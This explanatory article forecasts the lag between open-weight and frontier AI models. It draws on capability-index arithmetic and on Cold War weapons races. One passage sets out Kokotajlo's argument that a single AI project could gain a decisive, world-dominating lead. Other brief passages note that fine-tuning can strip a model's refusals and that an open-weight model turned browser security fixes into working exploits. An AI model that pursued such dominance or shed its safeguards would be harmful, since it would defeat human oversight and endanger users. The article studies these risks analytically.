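# Forecasting how far open-weight AI models trail the frontier, from the history of dual-use technologies

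## Open-weight models and forecasting from past cases

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model is available only through its developer's service. Frontier models, the most capable ones available to users at a given date, have mostly been closed, and the best open-weight models have trailed them by some months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the gap at about three months in early December 2026. Governments that write AI safety rules, and the people who will have to cope with AI misuse, need some idea of whether that gap will last. Because AI models have a short history, a forecaster can start with the much longer record of countries and companies copying each other's radar sets, jet engines and computer chips.

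### What a developer releases

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights. The program turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights by repeated multiplication and addition, and turns the result back into text. To train the model, the developer runs the program on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the output improves. The weights encode what the model has learned, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explained in a 2024 report. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *China Focus* (2026), a feature from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence.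 The resulting weights are stored as a file, which costs almost nothing to copy.

A closed model's weights stay on machines that the developer controls. Users send their requests to those machines, so the developer can refuse a request, keep a log, suspend an account, fix a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. Some closed models are more restricted than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models that outsiders cannot use at all, models available through an app, models that other companies' software can call, and models that customers can retrain on their own data without holding the weights. Models with downloadable weights are more open than these, and releases that also include the training code and data are more open still.

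Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, object that the phrase overstates what most developers release, since nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. This matters for forecasting because publishing weights gives everyone the finished model without the ability to make the next one.

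### Why publication is final

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open-weight releases "one-directional" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release.

Released weights are hard to withdraw because people copy them. Hugging Face, the website where developers typically post their weights, can delete a file, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can post it again. Developers can also release weights without a website. According to NTIA, the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral model in December 2023 through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file to one another and no central party can stop the traffic. Restricted release has failed too. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but within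 weeks the weights were circulating on the open internet.

A developer that releases a model's weights loses control over the model's behaviour as well as the file. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but the refusals depend on the weights, so a user can remove them by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that costs far less than the original. Licences forbid some uses, but people can ignore them. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's models, which Meta's terms prohibited. A developer that finds a fault can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

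The largest published models need data-centre hardware and skilled staff, so not everyone can run them as soon as they are released. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Heavy use of a large model also tends to take place in commercial data centres, where a legal order is more likely to work than it is against someone running a model on a laptop.

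### Who publishes, and why the delay matters

Meta was the leading publisher of open-weight models until 2024. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models, in the Harvard guest lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), includes only Meta's Llama models and two from Mistral before May 2024. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) regard Llama 2, released in July 2023, as the first open model to come near the frontier. They date the change of leadership to the end of 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek drew level with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. Of the ten releases on Lambert's timeline since January 2025, nine are Chinese: DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3, MiniMax-M1, and successive versions of Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. The tenth is OpenAI's gpt-oss. Two other American companies, Meta and Amazon, published weights in 2026 (for Muse Spark Open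 and Ergo, respectively), but in Raschka's comparison the best Chinese open-weight model was still well ahead of the best American one.

Lambert, in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, argues that very few businesses have a real monetary reason to release open models, and that most are seeking influence, since one good model wins users without a sales force. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, describes a more practical motive, which is that published weights can spread on other companies' machines when the developer lacks computing capacity. Moonshot ran short of capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3. Whatever the motive, the delay between closed and open-weight models depends on how long a follower takes to reach the frontier's earlier level and then to decide to publish. States that copied a rival's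 weapon generally kept the copy to themselves, so history provides much more evidence about how followers catch up than about their decision to publish.

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military or harmful uses. For example, the research group Epoch AI reported in October 2026, in a study listed on its *Open-weight models* page, that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same skill on their own code. When a dual-use technology spreads from its first developer to others, a process called diffusion, its harmful uses spread along with the useful ones. While an ability exists only in closed models, a handful of companies can watch for its abuse, and everyone else has some time to prepare by patching software or screening orders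 for dangerous DNA. Once an open-weight model has the ability, nobody can watch everyone who uses it.

Waiting for direct evidence about open-weight models is a poor substitute for forecasting. NTIA observed that researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so proof that a model's weights should have stayed private may come only after they are public.

### The outside view

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two ways of predicting how an undertaking will go, which Kahneman later named the inside view and the outside view. A forecaster taking the inside view studies the case itself, including its plan, people and likely obstacles. A forecaster taking the outside view starts with a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, and looks at how they turned out.

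Kahneman's favourite example of a forecast that ignored past cases was one of his own. He had joined a team in Israel that was writing a school course on decision-making. Its members guessed that they would finish in about two years, but they took eight. After they had guessed, Kahneman asked one member, an expert on curricula, how comparable teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had already known this when he guessed two years with everyone else.

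Kahneman and Tversky also proposed a way to combine the two views. The forecaster takes the average of the reference class, makes an intuitive estimate for the case in hand, and then asks how well such estimates have tracked outcomes in the past, expressed as a correlation *r* between 0 and 1. The corrected forecast is

average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − average).

If finished courses took eight years on average, the intuitive estimate is two years and *r* is 0.2, the forecast is 8 + 0.2 × (2 − 8), or 6.8 years. If *r* is 0, the details of the case don't affect the forecast, which is then the eight-year average. Even 6.8 years is too optimistic, because the average leaves out the teams that never finished.

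AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* applies the same approach to AI. It estimates the chance of a sudden jump in progress around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. It first treats AGI as just another technology and starts with a low probability, because single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress seem to have been rare. It then considers the arguments that AGI is different, and leaves the estimate roughly where it was because those arguments are "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

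The difficulty is choosing which class of past cases to use, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Kahneman's team could be classed as a curriculum project, a group of academics writing a book, or a small committee with a public sponsor. Each class has a different average, and calculating the averages doesn't show which class is right. A narrow class resembles the case closely but may hold only three or four examples, while a broad one holds many, most of them unlike the case. The choice makes a large difference for open-weight AI, because a forecaster who groups it with strategic weapons will expect a follower to need years, while one who groups it with pirated software will expect days. A forecaster who already favours an answer can usually find a class that supports it.

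### Features that speed or slow copying

A partial remedy is to sort past cases by what plausibly made copying fast or slow, then check where AI falls. One factor is whether the follower needs an object or information. Someone has to manufacture every jet engine, whereas a formula can spread after a single leak. AI involves both, since weights are information but the chips that produce and run them are scarce objects.

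Capital and tacit knowledge are the next hurdle. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. If a technology depends on it heavily, stolen documents will be less useful and the movement of skilled people will matter more. Frontier AI appears to involve a good deal of it. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, describes the work as accumulating small and medium improvements over time on expensive infrastructure, which is hard to copy from a single paper. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists several ways such knowledge can leave a leading company: researchers gossip, they change jobs, and outsiders reconstruct methods from public information.

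A visible success helps followers even if they learn nothing about how the leader achieved it, because knowing that something is possible removes the risk of spending years attempting something impossible. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the barrier that Roger Bannister broke in May 1954 and John Landy broke 46 days later. A company that sells access to a new model shows every competitor that it has succeeded, whereas a secret weapons programme may hide its success entirely.

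The last factor is how much the follower wants to catch up. It is easy to overlook because a list of long technological leads doesn't show whether anyone was trying to close them. A public request for such a list revealed this problem.

### Kokotajlo's request for examples

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical analogy that a fairly small lead in AI could enable one company or country to dominate the world. He thought a thirty-year lead was plausibly enough for domination during and after the Industrial Revolution. If AI makes progress ten to a hundred times faster, the equivalent lead is 0.3 to 3 years. It therefore matters a great deal whether anyone ever holds a three-year lead. While preparing a follow-up, he publicly asked for examples of companies or academic projects about that far ahead of their nearest competitors,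 and said solid statistics would be even better. He was not much interested in niches that nobody else wanted to enter.

People answered with individual cases. One was Google's search engine, which a rival with a much smaller budget had failed to match after more than a decade. Another was Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which worked with networked desktop computers in the 1970s, well before most businesses could buy them, but lost its advantage once mass production made good machines cheap. A third respondent claimed a lead of over ten years for a branch of computational geometry, then conceded that nobody can be sure of such a lead without seeing what every other group is doing, including those that keep their work quiet.

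In the most useful reply, the writer questioned the whole exercise, pointing out that NASA could be said to lead the world by fifty years in sending people to the Moon, but only because almost everyone, including NASA, had stopped thinking it was worth the money. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a project is far ahead of its competitors or pursuing something they don't want. Capable, well-funded rivals who are three years behind may be waiting to see whether the prize justifies the expense.

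Technologies that followers didn't want produce the longest leads, so including them in an average of historical lags creates a serious bias that makes copying look harder than it is. Several rich companies are clearly trying to catch the leaders in AI, so the relevant cases are those in which the follower was also trying to catch up.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later identified a separate mistake in his own argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 90 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower acquires 30 a year, the lead is three years. If progress speeds up tenfold, the same 90 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to hoard ten times as many ideas, which is hard if most of its own progress comes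 from discoveries that everyone can read. A five-year lag from the 1950s therefore cannot be used unadjusted in a forecast about AI. Even if the follower was just as determined and the secrets were just as well kept, a faster-moving field should show shorter lags.

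## What a lag is and how to measure it

Two analysts can compare the same pair of AI models and measure different lags, one of five months and the other of nearly eight, without either being wrong. They may be answering different questions or using different dates for the leading model. Anyone who forecasts from past technologies has to make the same choices, which can change the answer as much as the choice of cases does.

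### Two lags and a gap

Suppose that *L*(*t*) is the leader's level of ability at date *t*, and *F*(*t*) is the follower's. The capability gap is the difference between them on that date:

gap = *L*(*t*) − *F*(*t*)

The backward lag is how long ago the leader reached the level the follower has now. It is the length of time *b* for which

*L*(*t* − *b*) = *F*(*t*)

The forward lag is how long the follower will take to reach the level the leader has now, which is the *w* for which

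*F*(*t* + *w*) = *L*(*t*)

If the leader improves steadily by *p* points a month and the follower by *q*, the backward lag *b* is the gap ÷ *p* and the forward lag *w* is the gap ÷ *q*. The two lags are equal when *p* = *q*. If the leader gains 1.25 points a month and the follower gains 1, a gap of 8 points means a backward lag of 6.4 months and a forward lag of 8 months.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) notes that people who quote a gap in months usually mean the backward lag. The forward lag is a forecast that depends on guesses about future computing power, staff and research methods, and it can differ greatly from the backward lag. Soon after Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, scaling01 estimated its backward lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. For the forward lag, scaling01 expected Chinese models to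 need about eleven months to match Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had offered to selected organisations in April. That forecast used a preliminary score for Kimi K3 and a converted one for Mythos Preview, so the exact figure is uncertain.

In a finished historical case, the forward and backward lags are equal. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, so the forward lag from 1945 and the backward lag in 1949 were both four years. Completed historical lags are therefore forward lags, which makes them relevant to when open-weight models will match today's frontier. Today's backward lag for AI is also a completed forward lag, but it started some months ago, and the pace may have changed since.

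### How the ECI scale works

Historians can date when a follower caught up in building a bomb, because a bomb either explodes or doesn't. AI models improve gradually, so dating when one catches up with another requires a scale of ability. A single benchmark, or standard set of test questions, works as that scale only for a limited time. According to Epoch AI, the best models answer nearly every question correctly within one to three years, and after that their scores no longer show which model is better.

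The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* put the number at nearly 40. The method comes from the statistics of school examinations, where a pupil's chance of answering correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. For a model of ability *C* taking a benchmark of difficulty *D*,

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

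The difficulty *D* is the ability at which a model scores 50 per cent, and the slope *s* describes how sharply scores rise around that point. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability of 145 should score 27 per cent and a model at 155 should score 73 per cent. Models at 110 and 120 would both score almost nothing, so this benchmark could not separate them.

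Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the recorded scores. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, if enough other models link the tests. The scale's units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The scale has no maximum, and a gain of 10 points is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on it.

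A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score. Epoch AI refits everything when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if the model hasn't. Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch cites some evidence that open-weight developers do so more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are.

### Turning points into months

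An analyst converts a gap in points into a backward lag by dividing it by the number of points the frontier gains each month. An 8-point gap is a lag of 6.4 months if the frontier gains 1.25 points a month, but 3.2 months if it gains 2.5.

The pace of AI progress has in fact changed by about that much. Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Earlier kinds of model had gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 and finds that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since then. A follower 8 points behind the leader is 16 months behind at 6 points a year, but only about 7 months behind at 14 points a year. The lag more than halves while the gap in ability stays the same, so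 a falling lag doesn't by itself show that followers are doing better.

### How far behind was Kimi K2.6?

A real calculation involves more choices, because companies release models at irregular intervals and two models rarely have the same score. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.60 in a table that Epoch AI published that spring, and no closed model had exactly that score.

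The simplest method is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high as Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.60. That was Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.45, 18 November 2025), released about 5 months earlier. This probably underestimates the lag, because Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Kimi K2.6 and Google may have passed 151.60 some time before. An analyst can allow for this by drawing a straight line between the frontier models that scored just below and just above 151.60 and finding the date when it crosses that score. A line from GPT-5 (150.00, 7 August 2025) to Gemini 3 Pro crosses it in late September, which puts Kimi K2.6 nearly 7 months behind.

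However, that line skips GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI released on 7 October 2025. It scored 150.21, barely more than GPT-5 had two months earlier, so the line from GPT-5 shows progress in August and September that no released model had made. Starting from GPT-5 Pro instead moves the crossing to 25 October and cuts the lag to 5.8 months. The table lists other closed models released between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, such as GPT-5.1, but none scored higher than GPT-5 Pro.

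| Method | Leader's date | Lag of Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First closed model above it (Gemini 3 Pro) | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Line from GPT-5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 25 October 2025 | 5.8 months |
| Last frontier model below it (GPT-5 Pro) | 7 October 2025 | 6.4 months |
| Line from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro | 24 September 2025 | 6.8 months |
| Trend line through all frontier reasoning models | 31 August 2025 | 7.6 months |

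The last row uses the trend that Epoch AI fitted in September 2026, when refitting had already moved Kimi K2.6 to 151.00. The trend line passed that level at the end of August 2025, well before any model did, because that autumn's releases fell below the long-run trend. scaling01 still prefers fitted lines, arguing that they treat both sides alike and show whether the distance is growing. But fitted lines depend on the shape the analyst chooses and can hide a real break in the trend.

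The right method depends on the use. The first row is the right choice for measuring how long defenders had between a closed model reaching this level and an open-weight model doing so, because nobody outside the companies could use such a model before 18 November. A trend line is better for projecting the next few years, since one oddly timed release affects it less.

The lag also depends on the day it is measured, because it grows by a day every day between the follower's releases. In the September scores, no open-weight model passed Gemini 3 Pro until Kimi K3, which Epoch dates to 16 July 2026. By the method in the first row, the open-weight lag had reached 7.9 months on 15 July. The next day it was 4.4 months, because Kimi K3 had also passed every closed model released before March. A company announcing a new model will naturally quote the lag on release day, when it is shortest. Epoch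 AI avoids this by averaging the lag over every day in a period.

The scores are uncertain. The range for Kimi K2.6 was 148.4 to 159.3, which included the scores of most frontier models from the previous eight months. Epoch's main method therefore counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed model is better in more than 95 per cent of simulated refits. That rule produced an average lag of four months for early 2026, compared with six months when Epoch required the open-weight model's central score to be higher than the closed model's.

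### Ideas and clock time

The arithmetic of points and months also explains where Kokotajlo's argument from historical leads went wrong. Kokotajlo used military history to answer people who thought that no single AI project could dominate the world, because it would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when iron-hulled steamships could destroy them, and those ships soon became obsolete too. Several times in the past 300 years, he argued, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier. The other countries were safe because no country ever got thirty years ahead of its rivals.

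To show how an AI project might gain an equivalent lead, he imagined a set of projects that discover ideas and either publish each one or keep it secret. Every project can use the public ideas and its own secrets. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most ideas to work with, even if its rivals together discover far more. If having more ideas also speeds up discovery, that project's advantage grows.

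Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to become only slightly faster, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union got the bomb four years after the United States. Britain had failed to keep its early industrial methods at home, but he thought a whole economy leaked far more than one company would. He put the chance that a single project could dominate at 30 per cent or more, even if AI progress was gradual.

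He illustrated his later correction, that a lead in ideas is not a lead in time, with two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them keeps growing. If they accelerate at 3 metres per second per second, they are 22.5 metres apart four seconds after the first car sets off, and 76.5 metres apart after ten. But the second car still reaches every point on the ramp three seconds after the first. In the notation above, *F*(*t*) = *L*(*t* − 3), so the backward and forward lags both stay at three seconds while the distance grows. The two lags can therefore agree even when the pace is changing, as long as the follower retraces the leader's path with a fixed delay.

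In the car analogy, every project keeps all its ideas secret, which helps the leader. Kokotajlo thought it more realistic that most of the leader's new ideas, perhaps 90 per cent, would come from public discoveries, which the follower can use too. In the earlier example, the leader is 90 ideas, or three years, ahead when progress speeds up. Each year, both sides now gain the same 270 public ideas, while the leader adds 30 of its own and the follower adds 25. After a year the leader is 95 ideas ahead, but the follower now gains 295 ideas a year, so it needs less than four months to gain 95.

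He concluded that for such a leader, keeping a three-year lead through a tenfold speed-up would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century. A project that made a third of all the relevant progress itself would be in a stronger position, and he thought that could still be enough for domination.

The record of AI models is consistent with the correction but doesn't prove it. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held the top ECI score for about a year after its release in March 2023, while the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. If both leads had been the same number of points, the change in pace from 6 to 14 points a year would have shortened the lead from twelve months to about five. Something else must account for the rest, possibly the larger number of companies competing by the time of o1.

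### Adjusting a lag for pace

If lags shrink as a field speeds up, a forecaster applying a lag from the 1950s to AI should first divide it by a measure of how fast the field it came from was moving. There are two natural measures.

The pace-adjusted lag is the lag divided by the technology's doubling time, the time its performance takes to double. If the follower is *b* months behind and the leader's performance doubles every *d* months, the pace-adjusted lag is *b* ÷ *d* doublings, and the leader's present performance is 2^(*b* ÷ *d*) times the follower's. A chipmaker four years behind, in an industry that doubles the number of transistors on a chip every two years, is two doublings behind, so the leader's chips hold four times as many transistors.

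The ECI score is not a quantity that can double, so a doubling time for AI has to come from another measure. One candidate is the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. When the ECI was launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, that is a doubling every 4.3 months. Kimi K2.6, at 5.8 months behind, was therefore about 1.35 doublings behind, and the frontier could handle tasks roughly two and a half times as long. The chipmaker's lag is eight times as long in months but only one and a half times as long in doublings.

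Many strategic technologies have no obvious doubling time. A country's first atomic bomb, for instance, is an event with no curve behind it. For these a forecaster can divide the lag by the time the leader took to develop the technology:

relative lag = lag ÷ leader's development time

The Manhattan Project took about three years from its founding in 1942 to the first test, so the Soviet lag of four years gives a relative lag (the lag divided by the leader's development time) of about 1.4. A value above 1 means that a follower could have started on the day the leader succeeded, taken longer than the leader did, and still produced that lag. A value below 1 means that the follower either worked faster than the leader or started before the leader had finished. The weakness of this measure is that it depends on the starting date chosen for the leader. If we count the American effort from the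 discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938, it took six and a half years, and the relative lag falls to about 0.6.

Both adjustments assume that copying speeds up in proportion to everything else, but some steps won't. Building a factory takes years however fast software advances, and Kokotajlo expected spying to continue at roughly its old speed. If the slow steps account for most of the lag, the unadjusted figure is the better guide. A forecast should therefore give both the lag in years and the adjusted figures, and its result is more trustworthy when they support the same conclusion.

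### The parts of an open-weight lag

For open-weight models, the lag measured from one release to another has three parts:

lag = delay before starting + development time + delay before publishing

The delay before starting is the time from the leader's release to the day the follower begins work on its own version, and it can be negative. If a follower starts four months before the leader's release, spends nine months on development and publishes a month after finishing, the lag is −4 + 9 + 1, or 6 months. Rival AI companies mostly work in parallel, so a six-month lag is not evidence that anyone can build a frontier model in six months.

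Each part of a lag is affected by different things. News of a success can prompt a follower to start, stolen designs can shorten its development, and a shortage of equipment can lengthen it. None of these affects the decision to publish, which a company can delay for as long as it likes. Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max on 19 May 2026 but did not publish the weights. The model scored 153.55 in Epoch AI's September scores, just above Gemini 3 Pro, so a Chinese follower had matched Gemini 3 Pro in six months. The first open-weight model to do so was Kimi K3, after almost eight months. A forecaster who counted any Chinese model as a follower would have set the date when anyone could download a model this capable about two months too early.

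Leaders hold models back too, which shortens the measured lag. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April, though it may not have been the version that launched. If it was, a lag counted from the launch is six weeks shorter than the real lag in ability. The same problem affects secret weapons programmes, whose first success may become public years later or not at all.

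### Unfinished cases and missing ones

The lags discussed so far are all for followers that caught up. If a follower has not caught up yet, the case is censored, meaning that only a minimum lag is known. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026, scored 161.71 in the data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September, and no open-weight model had reached that score. The lag at that date was therefore more than four months.

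Leaving out cases where followers have not yet caught up makes copying look faster than it is, because slow cases are the most likely to be unfinished. Suppose followers matched four of six technologies, after 1, 2, 4 and 6 years, and have yet to match the other two after 3 and 8 years. The four finished cases average 3.25 years and suggest that every leader loses its advantage within six, although one leader has already kept its advantage for eight.

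Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, draws on all six leads. For each point at which a follower caught up, the forecaster calculates what share of the leads still running and under observation continued past it. Five of the six leads continued past year 1, and four of the remaining five continued past year 2. The lead observed for only 3 years then drops out of the calculation, leaving three. Two of those three continued past year 4, and one of the remaining two continued past year 6. Multiplying the shares gives 5/6 × 4/5 × 2/3 × 1/2, or about 22 per cent. On this estimate, roughly one lead in five lasts longer than six years, whereas the finished cases alone suggested that none do.

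The calculation assumes that followers who haven't caught up yet are still trying and have ordinary prospects of doing so, so it shouldn't include technologies the follower has lost interest in.

Selection bias is harder to correct because the missing cases leave no entry. Historians tend to write about copying when they have a copy to examine, such as a captured bomber that engineers rebuilt part by part. A programme that tried to imitate a rival's machine, failed and closed may survive only as a line in a budget. A forecaster who starts from famous copies will therefore overestimate how often and how quickly copying works. Including technologies that nobody wanted has the opposite effect and raises the average lag, as the replies to Kokotajlo's request for examples showed. The best list would begin with serious attempts to catch up, whether or not they succeeded, and would count each failure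 as a lead that lasted at least as long as the attempt.

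## Nuclear weapons, radar, missiles and satellites

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to match each other's weapons in the first decades of the Cold War, and several other states followed them. These races are useful for forecasting because the followers clearly wanted to catch up and most of the milestones have definite dates. The table gives the time from the leader's first success to each follower's, to the nearest month. For intercontinental missiles, the first success is the first flight over the missile's full range. MIRVs are warheads that travel on one missile and separate to hit different targets.

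| Milestone | Leader | Date | Follower | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic test | US | 16 July 1945 | USSR | 29 August 1949 | 49 |
| | | | UK | 3 October 1952 | 87 |
| | | | France | 13 February 1960 | 175 |
| | | | China | 16 October 1964 | 231 |
| First test with a large share of fusion energy | US | 1 November 1952 | USSR | 12 August 1953 | 9 |
| First two-stage hydrogen bomb of a megaton or more | US | 1 November 1952 | USSR | 22 November 1955 | 37 |
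| | | | UK | 8 November 1957 | 60 |
| | | | China | 17 June 1967 | 176 |
| | | | France | 24 August 1968 | 190 |
| Intercontinental missile, full range | USSR | 21 August 1957 | US | 28 November 1958 | 15 |
| | | | China | 18 May 1980 | 273 |
| First satellite | USSR | 4 October 1957 | US | 31 January 1958 | 4 |
| | | | France | 26 November 1965 | 98 |
| | | | China | 24 April 1970 | 151 |
| First satellite to return photographs of the ground | US | 18 August 1960 | USSR | 26 April 1962 | 20 |
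| Ballistic missile launched from a submerged submarine | US | 20 July 1960 | USSR | 10 September 1960 | 2 |
| | | | China | 12 October 1982 | 267 |
| Submarine with 16 ballistic missiles enters service | US | 30 December 1959 | USSR | 5 November 1967 | 94 |
| First MIRV flight test | US | 16 August 1968 | USSR | by 17 August 1973, when the US announced it | at most 60 |
| People on the Moon | US | 20 July 1969 | USSR | stopped work in May 1974 | more than 57 |

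### The choice of milestone

The Soviet Union took either nine months or three years to match the American hydrogen bomb, depending on what counts as one. In November 1952 the United States exploded a two-stage device, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel. It released as much energy as 10.4 million tons of TNT, but it weighed about 80 tons and used refrigerated liquid fuel, so no bomber could carry it. The Soviet device of August 1953 was small enough for a bomber, but it had only one stage and yielded about 0.4 million tons, mostly from fission. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage device in November 1955.

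In that test, the Soviet Union dropped the bomb from an aircraft, six months before the United States first did the same with a two-stage bomb in May 1956. The United States had, however, kept hydrogen bombs in its stockpile since 1954.

Brow's 2017 thesis for the US Air Force's School of Advanced Air and Space Studies, *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, counts the 1953 test and concludes that the Soviet Union had cut its imitation time to about nine months. The 1955 test is a fairer match, because the 1953 device was weaker and used a different design, so it was not an imitation.

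For missile submarines, the gap between the two countries varies even more with the milestone chosen. The Soviet Union fired a short-range ballistic missile from a surfaced submarine in September 1955, nearly five years before the first American launch from a submarine. The United States fired one from under water less than two months before the Soviet Union did. It also put to sea a submarine with sixteen such missiles, the weapon that mattered to military planners, almost eight years before the Soviet Union.

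The date of a country's first nuclear test is also a poor guide to the size of its arsenal. In 1960, eleven years after the first Soviet test, the United States had 3,127 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union had 354, according to Brow's figures. Factories had to produce each warhead, whereas AI models are easy to copy, so the dates of first success are the better comparison for open-weight models.

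### The second country and later ones

The table covers seven races that a second country finished. With one milestone from each race, the second country's median lag is between 15 and 37 months, depending on which hydrogen bomb and submarine count as the milestones. The ten lags for third and later countries have a median of about 175 months, or more than fourteen years.

Much of that difference comes from the delay before starting. Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* dates the French decision to build a bomb to 26 December 1954, so France's 175-month lag consisted of 113 months before the decision and 62 months of work. China began in 1955 and took nine years, less than half of its nineteen-year lag. The first four followers each took four to nine years once they had started.

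Countries that follow the first to develop a weapon can overtake each other. China tested its first atomic bomb more than four years after France, but tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb more than a year before France did. The step from the first atomic test to a two-stage test took China 32 months, the United States 87 and France 102.

The shortest lags in the table come from countries that were already working on the problem. This is clearest in the relative lag, which was about 1.4 for the Soviet atomic bomb. For the two-stage hydrogen bomb it was 1.1, counting American development from President Truman's decision in January 1950 to pursue the weapon. The American relative lag was 0.4 for the intercontinental missile and 0.2 for the satellite, counting Soviet development from the government's formal approvals in 1954 and 1956.

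An American army team had wanted to launch a satellite since before Sputnik, and had a suitable rocket, but the government had given the job to a rival navy project. The army received permission in November 1957 and put Explorer 1 into orbit 84 days later, which would have been too little time to develop the rocket. Short lags between rival AI companies resemble the satellite race more than the race for the first atomic bomb.

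### Nuclear programmes after 1970

*Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012) found that later nuclear weapons programmes took longer and succeeded less often than earlier ones. Seven countries, including the United States, launched dedicated projects before 1970, and all seven succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Ten more countries began between 1970 and 2001. Only three of them had succeeded by the time Hymans wrote, taking about seventeen years on average. If the technology had become easier to copy as knowledge of it spread, the later programmes should have been faster.

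Hymans measured the time from a government's decision to pursue the bomb to its first successful explosion, or to the date it had usable weapons if it did not test. He left out countries that had only explored the idea, such as Sweden and Switzerland. He also warned that every such list is unreliable because governments hide what they are doing, though other researchers' lists show the same trend.

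Individual countries varied widely around the seventeen-year average. South Africa took 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29. Here too, the length depends on which milestone counts as success. Hymans dated North Korea's success to its 2009 test because the 2006 test had largely failed. Pakistan's 18 years end when it reportedly had usable weapons, eight years before its first test.

The average also leaves out the countries that stopped. Syria's project lasted 6 years, South Korea's 8, Iraq's 9, Brazil's 12, Yugoslavia's 13 and Libya's 33. Iran's was 26 years old and unresolved when Hymans drew up his list. These are censored cases, which survival analysis can include:

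9/10 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.34

The three fractions apply to South Africa's success after 5 years, Pakistan's after 18 and North Korea's after 29. On this estimate, 90 per cent of projects begun since 1970 would still have no bomb after ten years, about two-thirds after twenty and a third after thirty. Six of the seven projects begun before 1970 succeeded within ten years.

The last fraction depends on two projects, North Korea's and Libya's, so the thirty-year figure is very rough. Governments are also more likely to abandon a project that is going badly, which would make the true times even longer. South Korea is a partial exception, because it stopped under American pressure.

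### Why the later programmes were slow

Hymans blames poor management. Scientists on the early projects had much control over their work, even in Stalin's Soviet Union. Most later projects belonged to governments with weak civil services, where a ruler could interfere in technical decisions, dismiss experts and reward loyalty over skill.

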